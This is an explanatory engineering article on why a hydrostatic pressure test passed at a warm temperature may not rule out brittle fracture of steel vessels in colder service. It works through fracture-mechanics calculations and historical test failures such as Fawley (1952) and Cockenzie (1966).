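# Hydrostatic test temperature and brittle fracture: when a passed pressure test does not cover service conditions

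## What is a hydrotest, and how does cold change steel?

In a hydrostatic test, or hydrotest, engineers fill a vessel or pipe with water, raise the pressure above the working pressure, hold it there, and check for leaks and bent metal. Construction codes require a pressure test for new vessels, and often another after a repair. Most of these vessels are made of carbon or low-alloy steel, which resists cracking well when warm but poorly when cold. The change can happen within twenty degrees, so a vessel can pass its test in a heated workshop and then split in winter at a lower pressure. It can also split during the test if the water is too cold.

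### The test, step by step

SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, tests new pressure vessels at 1.3 times the maximum allowable working pressure when the fluid is water, and at 1.1 times when it is gas. This ratio is called the test factor. A factor of 1.5 is also common. Some codes set the test pressure by stress instead. For example, the British standard cited in *Industrial Member Report Summary 599/1997* (Bell, 1997) requires the wall to carry at least 1.25 times its design stress.

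Under SLAC's written procedure, a technician checks the blanks and plugs that close the openings, fills the system, and vents as much air as practical. The water must be no colder than the surroundings and never below 70 °F (21 °C). *Managing Cold Temperature and Brittle Fracture Hazards in Pressure Vessels* (Benac, Cherolis and Wood, 2016) adds a precaution from the American (ASME) code that the steel and water should reach the same temperature before the pressure goes up. The metal's temperature is the one that matters, and in a thick wall it lags behind the water's.

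The technician then raises the pressure gradually, holds it for ten minutes, and lowers it to the working pressure for the close inspection. *Pressure Testing* (Lower, 2024) explains the ASME rules behind this order, which require people to stand away from the vessel while the pressure rises and allow inspectors to examine it only at or below working pressure. During the inspection, the vessel may leak only at temporary closures and seals, where the crew must direct the water away so that it does not hide a leak at another joint. If the vessel has distorted, the technician rejects it or has it repaired.

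Testers prefer water because it barely compresses, so it stores little energy that could be released if the wall fails. At 100 bar, a cubic metre of water holds roughly 23 kilojoules of compression energy, while a cubic metre of air could do about 18 megajoules of work as it expanded, some 800 times as much. AIChE (2013), the American chemical engineers' institute, illustrates the difference with balloons, since one full of air pops while one full of water makes hardly any noise. UKOPA (2025), the British association of pipeline operators, recommends water wherever it is feasible. Testers vent trapped air because even a pocket of it brings back some of the energy of a gas test. They still use gas for systems that cannot safely bear the weight of water or would be hard to dry afterwards. Even in a water test, the stretched wall stores energy like a spring, and it can throw pieces if it breaks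 in a brittle way.

Passing a hydrotest shows only that the vessel did not leak during the test. Inspectioneering's *System Integrity Verification Through Pressure Testing* (2024) treats mechanical integrity as an inference from that fact, and Bell writes that the test demonstrates integrity only "as far as possible". According to Lower, pressure above the working level exposes gross structural defects but not minor fabrication defects, fatigue or poor toughness. The test is therefore weakest at detecting the effects of cold, because toughness is the property that temperature changes most.

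### Three ingredients of a brittle fracture

A steel vessel under too much pressure normally bulges, thins and then tears, but in a brittle fracture it hardly deforms. *Fracture Analysis Diagram Procedures for the Fracture-Safe Engineering Design of Steel Structures* (Pellini and Puzak, 1963) describes a brittle crack as running through the wall at several thousand feet per second. The energy that drives it comes from the elastic stretch already in the metal. Unlike a ductile tear, which needs continuing overload to keep growing, a brittle crack that has started can cross a whole structure at a stress the designers thought ordinary.

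Benac and colleagues name three conditions for brittle fracture: a crack-like flaw, high tensile stress and low fracture toughness. Fracture toughness is a material's resistance to crack growth. Engineers combine the stress and the crack size into one quantity, the stress intensity, which rises with both. Fracture starts when the stress intensity reaches the fracture toughness.

Flaws are hard to avoid. *Proactive FFS*, by Macejko and Dux, lists gouges, dents, fatigue cracks, slag and unfused metal in welds, and cracks that grow in corrosive service. Brittle fractures often start at flaws that would have been harmless in warm metal.

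Pressure supplies only part of the stress in a vessel. Weld metal shrinks as it cools, but the colder plate around it resists, which leaves the joint in tension even with no outside load. In vessels left as welded, this residual stress can be as high as the yield strength, the stress at which steel begins to deform permanently, according to Wiesner, Garwood and colleagues (2001), in *Background to Requirements for the Prevention of Brittle Fracture*. Pellini and Puzak say the affected zone extends only one or two plate thicknesses either side of the weld in plates 25 to 50 mm thick. But flaws cluster in the same zone, and the tip of a crack there is under the combined stress from welding and pressure.

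One case that Pellini and Puzak investigated shows that residual stress alone can drive a long fracture in cold steel. A partly built pressure vessel, 65 mm thick, cracked at night with no pressure inside and nobody working on it. The fracture started from small cracks at the edge of a weld around a manhole and ran about 2.4 m before stopping. The steel was about 22 °C below the temperature at which it lost its ductility. Post-weld heat treatment relaxes much of this locked-in stress by heating the finished vessel, often to around 620 °C.

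### Why cold steel cleaves

The third ingredient, low toughness, is the one that changes with the weather. Ordinary structural steel is ferritic, meaning its iron atoms sit in a body-centred cubic lattice, with one at each corner of a cube and one in the middle. A metal deforms when dislocations, which are lines of misfit in the lattice, glide through it. In ferritic steel, the thermal vibration of the atoms helps dislocations move, so cooling makes movement harder and raises the yield strength. The stress needed for cleavage, which splits the crystal along its flat planes, changes much less with temperature.

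Under load, steel at the tip of a crack can either yield (deform permanently) or cleave (split through its grains). Warm steel yields first, which blunts the tip, and the surrounding metal takes up the load. In cold steel, the stress at the tip gets high enough to split a grain before the metal yields much. The split is a new sharp crack, and the process repeats in the next grain.

Aluminium alloys and austenitic stainless steels have a face-centred cubic lattice, in which dislocations move easily even in deep cold, so most of them show no such sudden change. The draft European standard that Wiesner and colleagues explain required weld metal in austenitic steel to absorb 40 joules in an impact test at −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, for service at or below that temperature. Ordinary carbon steel could not meet this requirement.

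### The Charpy curve

The impact test is the Charpy test, in which a pendulum breaks a small notched bar, usually 10 mm square, with one blow. The energy the bar absorbs, in joules or foot-pounds, indicates the toughness of the steel. Testing bars at a range of temperatures and plotting energy against temperature gives an S-shaped curve. Weld Australia's *Impact testing* describes its three parts: an upper shelf, where the bars break in a ductile way and absorb much energy; a lower shelf, where they break in a brittle way and absorb little; and a steep transition between them. The transition temperature marks this steep region, though its exact value depends on the definition used.

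The test became central to the subject after welded ships began to break during the Second World War. In January 1943, the tanker *Schenectady* split in two at its dock in still water. *Schenectady T2 tanker*, published by the British welding institute TWI, records fractures in 970 of the 4,694 ships the official inquiry considered.

Williams and Ellinger (1949), in *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, tested plates from 48 of the damaged ships, usually breaking four bars at each temperature. They defined the transition temperature as the point where the curve crossed 15 foot-pounds (20 J). Every plate in which a fracture had begun under normal operating conditions had a transition temperature of at least 69 °F (21 °C), while most of the ships had broken between 30 and 40 °F (−1 to 4 °C). Plates in which a running crack had stopped generally had lower transition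 temperatures. Yet nearly all this steel would probably have passed the tests its buyers required, which included slow pulls on unnotched bars but did not show how notched steel would behave in the cold.

A rise of 20 °F (11 °C) can change how steel breaks. Pellini and Puzak fired explosive charges above plates of wartime ship steel, each with a small brittle weld to start a crack. At 20 °F (−7 °C) the plate broke flat. At 40 °F it bulged before it broke, and the bulge deepened with each further 20 °F, until at 140 °F (60 °C) the charge produced only short tears. They called the highest temperature at which the plate broke flat the nil-ductility transition temperature. From tests on many steels, mostly 19 to 32 mm thick, they also concluded that a running crack in a plate loaded to half its yield stress will stop once the plate is about 17 °C warmer than that temperature.

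If a steel's nil-ductility temperature is 0 °C, a plate at 20 °C is more than 17 °C above it, so a crack running through the plate at half the yield stress stops. At 0 °C, the same crack under the same stress continues through the plate.

TWI's *Mechanical Testing Notched Bar or Impact Testing* warns that Charpy results are qualitative and cannot be used to calculate fracture toughness. Engineers do convert them with empirical formulas, but the three that Wiesner and colleagues compare give 76, 81 and 99 MPa√m for the same 27 joules. Small errors in the bar also affect the result. Williams and Ellinger had a set of bars with notches 0.2 mm too shallow, which absorbed 56 per cent more energy at 30 °F than correct ones. The test is good for ranking steels and locating the transition, but it is a poor substitute for measuring toughness directly.

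### What moves the curve

Steels of the same grade can have different transition temperatures. Carbon tends to raise the transition temperature, though results for the ship plates varied so widely that Williams and Ellinger found no single element with a marked effect. Nickel lowers it, so the European draft set the same 40-joule requirement at −196 °C for steel with 9 per cent nickel. Coarse grains reduce toughness. TWI's *Notched Bar or Impact Testing Part II* explains that in carbon and low-alloy steel, toughness is usually lowest close to the edge of a weld, where the heat has made the grains grow.

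Thickness matters for a mechanical reason. In a thick plate the surrounding metal stops the crack tip from contracting sideways, which hinders yielding and lets the stress build up. Thick plates also cool more slowly at the mill and tend to have coarser grains. The size effect appears even in Charpy bars of identical steel. One formula that Wiesner and colleagues give for the shift, in degrees Celsius, is

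ΔT = −0.7 (10 − *t*)²

where *t* is the thickness of the bar in millimetres. A 5 mm bar then has its transition 17.5 °C lower than a standard 10 mm one, so a good result from a thin sample can flatter a thick wall.

Fabrication does damage of its own. Williams and Ellinger found that bars from beside flame-cut edges absorbed up to 48 per cent less energy than bars from the middle of the same plate, and near the marks of a welding arc the loss reached 55 per cent. Cold deformation was worse. They stretched samples of one steel, aged them for two hours at 100 °C, and measured the transition again:

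| Stretch before ageing | Transition temperature |
|---|---|
| None | 66 °F (19 °C) |
| 2 per cent | 112 °F (44 °C) |
| 4 per cent | 134 °F (57 °C) |

A plate that someone has bent cold or straightened after an accident may thus be brittle on a summer day, whatever its certificate shows.

### A test warmer than service, and a test too cold

A bounding test is at least as severe as service in every respect that matters to the failure in question. The same hydrotest can be bounding for one kind of failure but not for another. Suppose a vessel passes at 1.3 times its working pressure in water at 21 °C and then works at −10 °C. The test is bounding for bursting by plain overload, because the pressure was higher than in service and the steel was if anything slightly weaker (yield strength rises in the cold). It may not be bounding for brittle fracture. The stress was higher in the test, but so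 was the toughness, perhaps by a larger factor, so a crack that did not spread in the test may spread at −10 °C.

Passing a hydrotest rules out cracks large enough to cause failure at the test temperature. Bell notes that a warm test also acts as a preload that improves a vessel's later resistance to brittle fracture. The size of each benefit depends on the specific values involved.

Testing with colder water is a risky remedy, because a test below the transition temperature overloads the steel when it is most brittle. It can destroy a vessel that would have run safely for years at a warmer working temperature. Benac and colleagues describe a thick-walled separator that cracked during a hydrotest after a crew had added a nozzle. The welding and stress relief were done properly. The crew filled the vessel, stopped at nightfall, and resumed the next morning, and it cracked as the pressure rose.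 Overnight, the metal had cooled below the minimum temperature for a wall of that thickness.

SLAC's minimum test temperature of 21 °C helps prevent accidents of this kind. It also means that any vessel that operates below 21 °C was tested at a temperature higher than its operating temperature.

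## When does a warm test say anything about cold service?

Whether a passed warm test rules out brittle fracture in colder service depends on whether the stress or the toughness falls by a larger fraction from test to service. If the stress drops by a quarter, the test was more severe than service if the toughness drops by a fifth, but less severe if it drops by a third.

### The largest flaw a test can leave behind

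For a crack in a simple structure, the stress intensity is

K = Yσ√(πa)

where σ is the stress that would act at that spot without the crack, *a* is the depth of the crack, and Y is a number that depends on its shape and position. Benac and colleagues use Y = 1.12 for a relatively small crack. With stress in megapascals and depth in metres, K comes out in MPa√m, the unit of fracture toughness. Doubling the stress has the same effect on K as making the crack four times as deep.

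Setting K equal to the toughness of the steel at temperature T, written K_mat(T), and solving for *a* gives the depth at which a crack starts to run, the critical flaw size. A vessel that has held the test stress at the test temperature therefore contains no flaw deeper than

a_test = (1/π) × (K_mat(T_test) / (Yσ_test))²

The same formula with the service stress and the service temperature gives a_service, the smallest flaw that would break the vessel in use.

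Engineers overloaded structures to expose bad material before anyone did this calculation. According to Chell, McClung and colleagues (1994), in *Significant Issues in Proof Testing*, a review written for NASA, the first quantitative interpretation of a passed test dates from 1959 and used fracture mechanics. They also stress that a flaw of depth a_test is hypothetical. The vessel may contain no such flaw, but the test does not rule one out, so the engineer has to assume it is there.

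The test is bounding for brittle fracture if a_test is smaller than a_service. Writing out both formulas and cancelling what they share leaves a simple condition:

K_mat(T_service) / K_mat(T_test) > σ_service / σ_test

At the permitted working pressure, the right-hand side is one divided by the test factor, or 0.77 for a factor of 1.3 and 0.67 for 1.5. So a test at 1.3 times that pressure covers cold service only if the steel keeps more than 77 per cent of its toughness when it cools from the test temperature to the service temperature. For the few materials that get tougher in the cold, the condition holds at any test factor above 1.

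The condition no longer includes the crack's shape, which is useful because the shape of an undetected flaw is unknown. But Y cancels only if the test and service load the crack in the same way. A vessel's worst stresses may occur during start-up, when one face of the wall is hotter than the other, and water pressure does not reproduce those stresses. The condition also makes no allowance for crack growth. A flaw that just survived the test may later lengthen by fatigue or corrosion, so Chell and colleagues calculate the vessel's remaining life as the time that flaw takes to grow from a_test to a_service.

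### How fast the toughness falls

Using the condition requires the toughness at two temperatures, and Charpy energies are a poor source for it. Engineers often use the Master Curve instead, which the Finnish researcher Kim Wallin and colleagues developed from a model of how cleavage starts. The American standards body ASTM adopted it in 1997 as the test method E1921. The curve assumes that ferritic steels all lose toughness along the same path, and that one steel differs from another only in where the path sits on the temperature scale. A single number, the reference temperature T0, fixes the position. As TWI's *What is the fracture toughness master curve* explains, T0 is the temperature at which the median toughness of 25 mm thick specimens is 100 MPa√m. At any other temperature in the transition region, in degrees Celsius,

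median K_mat = 30 + 70 × exp(0.019 × (T − T0))

The median fracture toughness is about 211 MPa√m 50°C above T0 and about 57 MPa√m 50°C below it. At still lower temperatures, the curve flattens towards 30 MPa√m, though TWI warns that it may not fit measurements on the lower shelf.

An example vessel is made of steel with T0 = 40 °C, which is poor by present standards. Its design stress is 138 MPa, and its wall is thick enough for Y = 1.12 to hold for deep cracks. It undergoes its hydrostatic test at 20 °C and operates at −20 °C.

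| Condition | Stress | Median toughness | Critical flaw size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 20 °C, factor 1.3 | 179 MPa | 78 MPa√m | 48 mm |
| Test at 20 °C, factor 1.5 | 207 MPa | 78 MPa√m | 36 mm |
| Service at −20 °C | 138 MPa | 52 MPa√m | 37 mm |

The toughness ratio is 52/78, or 0.67, well below the 0.77 that a factor of 1.3 requires. Suppose the wall has a crack 42 mm deep. In the test, the stress intensity at the crack reaches 73 MPa√m, which is below the toughness of 78, so the vessel passes. In service the stress intensity is 56 MPa√m, but the toughness has dropped to 52, so the vessel breaks at a load 23 per cent lower than the test load. A vessel with any crack between 37 and 48 mm deep would likewise pass the test and break in service.

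A test factor of about 1.49 would just close the gap. A factor of 1.5 leaves a margin of less than a millimetre, which allows almost no crack growth. Alternatively, the crew could keep the factor at 1.3 and use colder water. At 8 °C the median toughness is 68 MPa√m, and the test would then break the vessels that would otherwise break in service. Chell and colleagues consider this sharper screening the main advantage of a cold test, and the larger number of vessels lost during testing its drawback. The owner could also keep the test unchanged and restrict the service temperature. On the same figures, a test at 20 °C covers working temperatures down to about −5 °C with a factor of 1.3, and down to about −21 °C with 1.5.

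Better steel does not improve the ratio of service toughness to test toughness. With T0 at −30 °C, the median toughness falls from 211 MPa√m at 20 °C to 115 at −20 °C, a ratio of 0.54, because this steel crosses the steep part of the curve between test and service. The test is therefore weaker evidence about cold fracture than it was for the poor steel. This weakness matters less, though, because the critical flaw size in service is about 175 mm by the formula. That is deeper than most vessel walls, and a crack that large would normally cause a leak or be obvious to an inspector before the vessel fractured. A very brittle steel is near the floor of the curve at both temperatures, so its ratio is close to 1 and a passed test is good evidence about cold service. Chell and colleagues similarly conclude that the logic of the overload test is easiest to justify for brittle materials, while tough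 ones tolerate such large cracks that the test removes few of them.

The crack depths in the table are also large. An ultrasonic examination should find a 37 mm crack in an accessible weld. Where inspectors can reliably find smaller flaws than the test rules out, the safety calculation can start from the inspected size instead. Chell and colleagues point out that yielding at the crack tip makes the true critical size somewhat smaller than the linear formula gives. The example is most useful for its ratios, which do not depend on the wall being unusually thick.

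### Scatter in the toughness

The Master Curve gives a median, and half of all specimens fall below it. Cleavage starts at a weak point somewhere along the crack front, such as a brittle particle, and whether a given crack has one close to its tip is partly luck. The method describes this spread too. At a given temperature, the toughness that a fraction F of specimens fail to reach is

K_F = 20 + (ln(1/(1 − F)))^¼ × (11 + 77 × exp(0.019 × (T − T0)))

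On this basis, 90 per cent of results for the example steel fall between 50 and 104 MPa√m at 20 °C, and between 37 and 67 MPa√m at −20 °C.

Which values belong in the screening calculation? In most safety assessments, the engineer takes a low toughness and is then on the safe side. For a passed test that is wrong. If the steel around the flaw happened to be tough, a larger flaw could have survived, so the cautious choice for a_test is a high toughness. For a_service it is a low one. Chell and colleagues recommend this pairing because a crack may sit in good steel during the test and later grow into poor steel. In the example it changes the result completely:

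| Toughness assumed | At 20 °C | At −20 °C | Test factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median both times | 78 MPa√m | 52 MPa√m | 1.49 |
| Low both times | 50 MPa√m | 37 MPa√m | 1.36 |
| High both times | 104 MPa√m | 67 MPa√m | 1.55 |
| High in test, low in service | 104 MPa√m | 37 MPa√m | 2.8 |

A test factor of 2.8 would stress the wall to 388 MPa, well above the yield strength of ordinary carbon steel plate, so no such test is possible. With the cautious pairing, a vessel with a flaw between 18 and 85 mm could pass a test at a factor of 1.3 and then break in service.

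This is probably too pessimistic for a crack that does not grow. The weak points near its tip are the same in cold service as they were in the test, so the middle rows of the table are the better guide. Chell and colleagues accept matched values where an engineer can show that the steel does not vary much around the flaw and along its likely path. They also suggest calculating probabilities instead of seeking a guarantee. A higher test factor makes the vessel more likely to break in the test and less likely to break later, and the owner can weigh these two risks. However, few owners know the distribution of flaws in their vessels or the spread of toughness in their steel, which the calculation requires.

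Matched values are hardest to defend in welds. The E1921 procedure assumes steel with uniform properties, and the current edition warns that a multipass weld can contain local brittle zones (ASTM, 2024). Treating such a weld as uniform gives a wrong T0 and non-conservative bounds. A weld might therefore pass the test with a crack tip in sound metal, and the crack would need to grow only a few millimetres to reach a zone where the calculated curve does not apply.

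### Weld stresses and the Oak Ridge vessel

The calculation so far includes only the stress from pressure. An unrelieved weld also has residual stress around it, which acts both in the test and in service and is not multiplied by the test factor. Suppose the weld in the example adds a uniform 100 MPa. The total stress is then 279 MPa in the test and 238 MPa in service, a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.77. For the test to cover service, the steel would have to keep 85 per cent of its test-temperature toughness at the service temperature, but it keeps only 67 per cent.

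Critical flaw sizes shrink as well. The test now removes flaws deeper than about 20 mm, but a 12 mm flaw is enough to break the vessel in service. A careless repair might leave flaws this deep. Closing the gap by pressure alone would take a test factor of 1.84. If the residual stress were 350 MPa, about the yield strength of a stronger vessel steel, the ratio would reach 0.92, and the overload would add little to the existing load on the crack. Real weld stresses change from tension to compression within the wall, so these figures apply to a crack that lies wholly in the tensile part.

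Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the underlying theory in 1978 on a vessel, V-8, with a full-sized wall 152 mm thick. The test concerned half-bead welding, a repair method used in nuclear power that avoids the heat treatment that normally follows welding. Levine summarised the results for the licensing office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Structural Integrity of Weld Repaired Pressure Vessels*. The team cut a notch in an original weld about 20 mm from the edge of a half-bead repair, where the residual stress was high, and cycled the pressure until a sharp crack had grown to about half the wall thickness. They then cooled the vessel to about −20 °C, which gave the steel around the crack a toughness of about 100 MPa√m, and raised the pressure.

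The crack ran at 0.4 times the design pressure. The team had predicted this by adding the stress intensities from the weld and the pressure. The weld contributed more. The crack stopped when its tip reached metal with lower residual stress. It ran again at 0.96 times the design pressure, and the vessel leaked without bursting.

Two earlier tests in the same programme show that a warm test would have hidden the effect of residual stress. In both, the wall had the same thickness but a much deeper crack, about 140 mm, and the steel was on its upper shelf. V-7A was tested at about 90 °C and exceeded 110 per cent of the design pressure before it leaked. In V-7B, the crack tip lay in the heat-affected zone of a half-bead repair, and the residual stress made no significant difference to the pressure at which the vessel failed. Levine explains the contrast by yielding. Once the metal around the crack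 has stretched by more than the weld shrank, little residual stress is left to drive fracture, but cold steel cracks before it has stretched that far.

A warm hydrotest therefore does not test for the effect of residual weld stress, one of the main causes of cold fracture. If the steel is on its upper shelf, this stress contributes little to failure in the test, but in cold service it can contribute more than the pressure. The experiment supports adding the stresses together, as the screening calculation does, but it does not check the screening itself, because no vessel was put through a warm test and then loaded cold. The cracks in V-8 and the warm vessels were also in different places. V-7B's was in the repair's heat-affected zone, which was tougher than the weld metal around V-8's. Levine recommended that owners who use the repair without further stress relief either analyse it assuming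 residual stress at yield level, or measure the stresses and show that they are acceptable.

### What a warm overload does to the crack

The hydrotest changes the crack and the stresses around it. This is a serious argument against the calculations above, which all assume that both stay the same. The test is also a warm prestress, the preload whose benefit Bell notes.

The overload permanently stretches a small zone of warm steel at the crack tip, which blunts the tip. When the pressure comes off, the surrounding wall springs back and puts this zone in compression. Cooling then raises the steel's yield strength, which preserves this state. A later load in the cold must overcome the compression before it can pull the tip apart, and the tip is now blunter.

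Something similar happens to the weld. Suppose the residual stress is already at yield, 260 MPa, and the test pressure would add another 179 MPa. The metal cannot carry the extra stress, so it stretches. When the pressure comes off, the stress there falls by 179 MPa, to 81 MPa. Service pressure then raises it to 219 MPa, compared with 260 MPa without the test. This calculation ignores hardening, but according to Chell and colleagues, measurements before and after overloads do show lower peaks. However, if an overload squeezes a spot that is already in compression until it yields, unloading leaves tension behind. Chell and colleagues know of one notched bar that broke for this reason during unloading.

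The evidence for the benefit at the crack tip is strong. *Analysis of Warm Prestress Data* (Macdonald, Embley and colleagues, 1995) combined five sets of experiments on two reactor vessel steels, 119 specimens in all. The experimenters loaded each cracked specimen warm, removed some, all or none of the load, cooled the specimen, and loaded it until it broke. Every specimen broke at a higher stress intensity than comparable specimens that had not been loaded warm. None broke while the load was falling. Large cylinders behaved the same way. In one thermal shock experiment at Oak Ridge, a crack did not run under a stress intensity of 154 MPa√m, even though the steel had cooled to a toughness of 50 MPa√m.

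That cylinder never lost its load between warm and cold, however, and a hydrotest ends with the pressure at zero. Full unloading gives a smaller benefit. For this case Macdonald and colleagues fitted an equation which, converted to MPa√m, reads

K_frac = −3.0 + 0.51 × K_warm + 0.65 × K_mat

where K_warm is the stress intensity in the warm overload, K_mat the ordinary toughness in the cold, and K_frac the stress intensity at which the prestressed crack breaks.

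In the worked example, the deepest flaw that survives the test at 1.3 is 48 mm. The test loaded it to 78 MPa√m, and the steel's cold toughness is 52 MPa√m, so the equation gives a K_frac of about 71 MPa√m. The service load on that flaw produces only 60 MPa√m, so the flaw would probably hold, although the cold toughness alone predicts that it would break the vessel. The same is true of shallower flaws down to 37 mm. This may partly explain why fewer vessels break in the cold than the plain screening sum would suggest. But the equation has a standard error of about 10 MPa√m. Two standard errors below the estimate is about 50 MPa√m, which is less than the service load produces and no better than the steel's toughness without prestress, so the benefit is likely but not large enough to rely on in this case.

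The benefit also depends on the overload, and a weak one gives almost none. Tearing during the overload can cancel part of the benefit. In another Oak Ridge experiment, a crack tore by 2.9 mm before the final break and failed at 199 MPa√m, against a prediction of 228 MPa√m from the companion equation for partial unloading. Macdonald and colleagues therefore limit their equations to cracks that have not torn. This makes the equations harder to apply to warm tests, because the flaws nearest to failing the hydrotest are the most likely to tear. Sattari-Far and Wallin (2005), in *Application of Master Curve Methodology for Structural Integrity Assessments of Nuclear Components*, also note that cleavage in the transition region often follows some ductile growth.

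The strongest objection to relying on a past warm test is that cracks grow in service. The protected zone at the crack tip is small, and a crack can grow past it with a little fatigue or corrosion. For this reason Chell and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave the benefit out of the calculation, although codes do give past tests some credit under conditions they specify. A crack that forms after the hydrotest gets no benefit, because it was never subjected to the warm overload.

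## Why have vessels broken during the test itself?

A warm overload protects a cracked vessel only if the vessel survives it, and some vessels have broken during the test. *Damage Control* (Prueter, 2023) records that a 250-foot (76 m) standpipe at Gravesend, Long Island, failed by brittle fracture during its acceptance test in 1886. The most instructive cases come from Britain between 1952 and 1966, because investigators there examined the broken steel closely enough to separate, at least roughly, the effect of the flaw from that of the cold.

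### Two oil tanks at Fawley, 1952

An oil tank carries no pressure beyond the weight of its contents, so it is hydrotested by filling it with water. Most stored oils are 0.7 to 0.9 times as dense as water. A full water test therefore loads the shell 1.1 to 1.4 times as heavily as service does, according to de Wit (1990), in *Brittle Fracture of Old Storage Tanks Can Be Prevented*.

Early in 1952, Esso was hydrostatically testing a new crude oil tank at Fawley in Hampshire. TWI's *Fawley crude oil storage tank* gives its size as 42 m across and 16 m high. The shell had nine rings of welded plate, 28 mm thick at the bottom and 6 mm at the top. The steel had a specified strength but no guaranteed toughness. Inspectors had cut boat-shaped samples from the welds to check them, and welders had then filled the grooves.

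Filling began on 30 January and stopped when a vertical crack 0.6 m long opened at one of the filled grooves. The crew emptied the tank, repaired the crack and started filling again on 11 February, with the air near freezing and the water at 4 °C. On 12 February, when the water had reached 90 per cent of the tank's height, a vertical fracture ran through all nine rings. The shell tore away from the bottom and collapsed, leaving the roof lying on the base.

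Water 14.4 m deep produces a stress of about 106 MPa in the bottom ring. De Wit gives 109 MPa, or 51 per cent of the yield strength. A full tank of crude oil, at 0.85 times the density of water, would produce about 100 MPa. The tank therefore broke at a load only slightly above its ordinary working load.

The fracture started at a very small cavity in another filled groove, in the weld between the two lowest rings. This puzzled the investigators, because much larger defects elsewhere in the shell had not caused it to break. The plate met its specification, though its Charpy transition lay between about 0 and 15 °C. The investigators found no sign of a shock load and closed the investigation without explaining how the fracture began.

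About a month later the neighbouring gas oil tank, 45.7 m across and of the same steel, split during its own test. The water was again at 4 °C, and de Wit's stress estimate of 100 MPa implies that the tank was roughly four-fifths full. This time the fracture started at a partly repaired crack in a vertical weld of the bottom ring. The crack's faces were black, which showed that it already existed when welding was done nearby.

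Later studies identified repair welding as the probable cause of both fractures, because it embrittles the metal at the tip of an existing flaw by heating and straining it. In the experiments on wartime ship plate, a 2 per cent stretch followed by mild ageing raised the transition temperature by 25 °C. A similar shift at Fawley would have left the metal at the small cavity brittle even on a warm day, while the plate around the larger defects was only marginal. That would explain why the smaller flaw broke the tank.

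According to TWI, the practical lessons were to X-ray the welds instead of cutting samples from them, and to buy plate with a minimum Charpy value. De Wit also advises against water tests in cold weather. Besides endangering the tank, a cold test may give a tank that survives it less protection, because cold metal around a flaw may not yield enough to relieve the peak stresses and blunt the crack tip.

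### Thicker walls, 1963 to 1965

The Fawley tanks were thin compared with pressure vessels. By the early 1960s fabricators were welding walls several times thicker, and Pellini and Puzak describe a vessel with a 76 mm wall that failed its hydrotest. It was 2.3 m in diameter and a companion to the partly built vessel that had cracked at night with no pressure inside. It had a weld crack, 38 mm by 19 mm, on the inner surface at the edge of a manhole reinforcement. The fabricator had stress-relieved the vessel, so residual welding stresses were low.

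The explanation was a mistake in an earlier heat treatment, which a tensile test revealed after the failure. Someone had cooled the plate slowly in the furnace instead of in air, which left it with little more than half its expected yield strength. The full test stress of 262 MPa therefore brought the whole shell to the point of yielding, at a temperature about 8 °C below the steel's nil-ductility temperature. If the plate had had its expected strength, Pellini and Puzak's method would have predicted that so small a flaw would not cause a fracture.

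A boiler shell for the Sizewell nuclear power station also broke under hydrostatic test, and a special report covered the failure in 1964. Irvine, a specialist from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, cites it in his lecture course *Fracture* (1970) as a warning about large volumes of water. A big vessel holds so much water that its release can drive long cracks, throw fragments and send out a wave.

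An accident in December 1965 confirmed this. John Thompson, a manufacturer in Wolverhampton, was testing an ammonia converter for ICI's plant at Immingham. TWI's *John Thompson pressure vessel* describes a 167-tonne cylinder, 18.2 m long and 1.7 m in internal diameter, with walls 150 mm thick, made of steel containing manganese, chromium, molybdenum and vanadium. It was designed for 35 MPa at 120 °C, and the test was to reach 48 MPa at no less than 7 °C.

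Leaks at the bolted end cover forced the crew to lower and raise the pressure several times. The converter broke when the pressure first reached 34 MPa, with the air and water below 10 °C. Four large pieces flew off, and one weighing about 2 tonnes went through the workshop wall and landed 46 m away. One person suffered a minor injury.

Throwing 2 tonnes that far takes at least 0.45 megajoules. At 34 MPa the water in the converter held roughly 10 megajoules, and Irvine notes that the stretched steel of a water-filled vessel stores energy of the same order as the water. Thomson (2013) therefore oversimplifies in *Learning from Ignorance*, a history of pressure vessel failures, by expecting only a bang and a flood when a water test fails.

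The investigators traced the fracture to two small cracks about 15 mm below the outer surface, beside the weld that joined the end forging to the shell. Hydrogen absorbed during welding had probably caused them. The welders had stopped heating the joint as soon as they finished welding, which gave the hydrogen little time to escape. The fracture spread from the cracks into the weld metal, which absorbed only 12 to 25 J in Charpy tests at 7 °C. The specification required 38 J at 20 °C.

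The weld metal was brittle partly because its heat treatment had gone wrong. The procedure required six hours at 620 to 660 °C. The operators monitored the furnace with pyrometers lowered from its roof, but later measurements on similar parts suggested that the weld itself had reached only 520 to 610 °C. The inadequate heat treatment also left some of the residual stress from welding in place.

Even correct heat treatment might not have saved the converter. When the investigators reheated some of the broken weld metal at 650 °C for six hours, its Charpy values improved considerably, but only at 20 °C and above. The buyer had asked for toughness at 20 °C but allowed a test at 7 °C, so a weld that met the specification could still have been brittle during the test. Lower residual stress would have helped, but the gap between those two temperatures was a fault in the requirements themselves.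 The British Welding Research Association recommended pressure testing above the transition temperature and using fracture mechanics to judge thick, strong steels.

### The Cockenzie boiler drum, 1966

Five months later, on 6 May 1966, a boiler drum broke during a hydrotest at Cockenzie, a coal-fired power station under construction in East Lothian. Babcock and Wilcox had built the drum from Ducol W30, a steel with the same main alloying elements as the converter's. The drum was 22.8 m long, with an internal diameter of 1.67 m and walls 141 mm thick. *Pressure Vessel Failures* (Theobald, 1984), a lecture by the chief boiler inspector of Tamil Nadu, gives the design pressure as 2,775 psi (19.1 MPa) at 734 °F (390 °C), and the temperature that morning as 44 °F (7 °C).

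The drum had already passed several tests. By Thomson's count the last test was its seventh pressurisation, and four of the earlier ones had reached about 4,100 psi (28.3 MPa), roughly 1.5 times the working pressure. Irvine counts five cycles in total. The first full test took place at the maker's works in June 1964. In the last test the water was at about 8 °C, and the drum broke at 3,980 psi, 3 per cent below a pressure it had held before. A section about 5 m long broke away and the water poured onto the men below, none of whom was seriously injured.

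The fracture began beside a replacement nozzle. During construction, the makers had found the original defective, chipped and ground it out, and welded in a new one. Magnetic inspection of the new welds found no defects. Yet the broken surface showed an old crack 330 mm long and 90 mm deep, almost two-thirds of the way through the wall. Heat had darkened its faces, so it must have existed during at least part of the final heat treatment at 650 °C. The inquiry thought this treatment had probably produced the crack, and recommended ultrasonic examination of nozzle welds after all heat treatment was complete.

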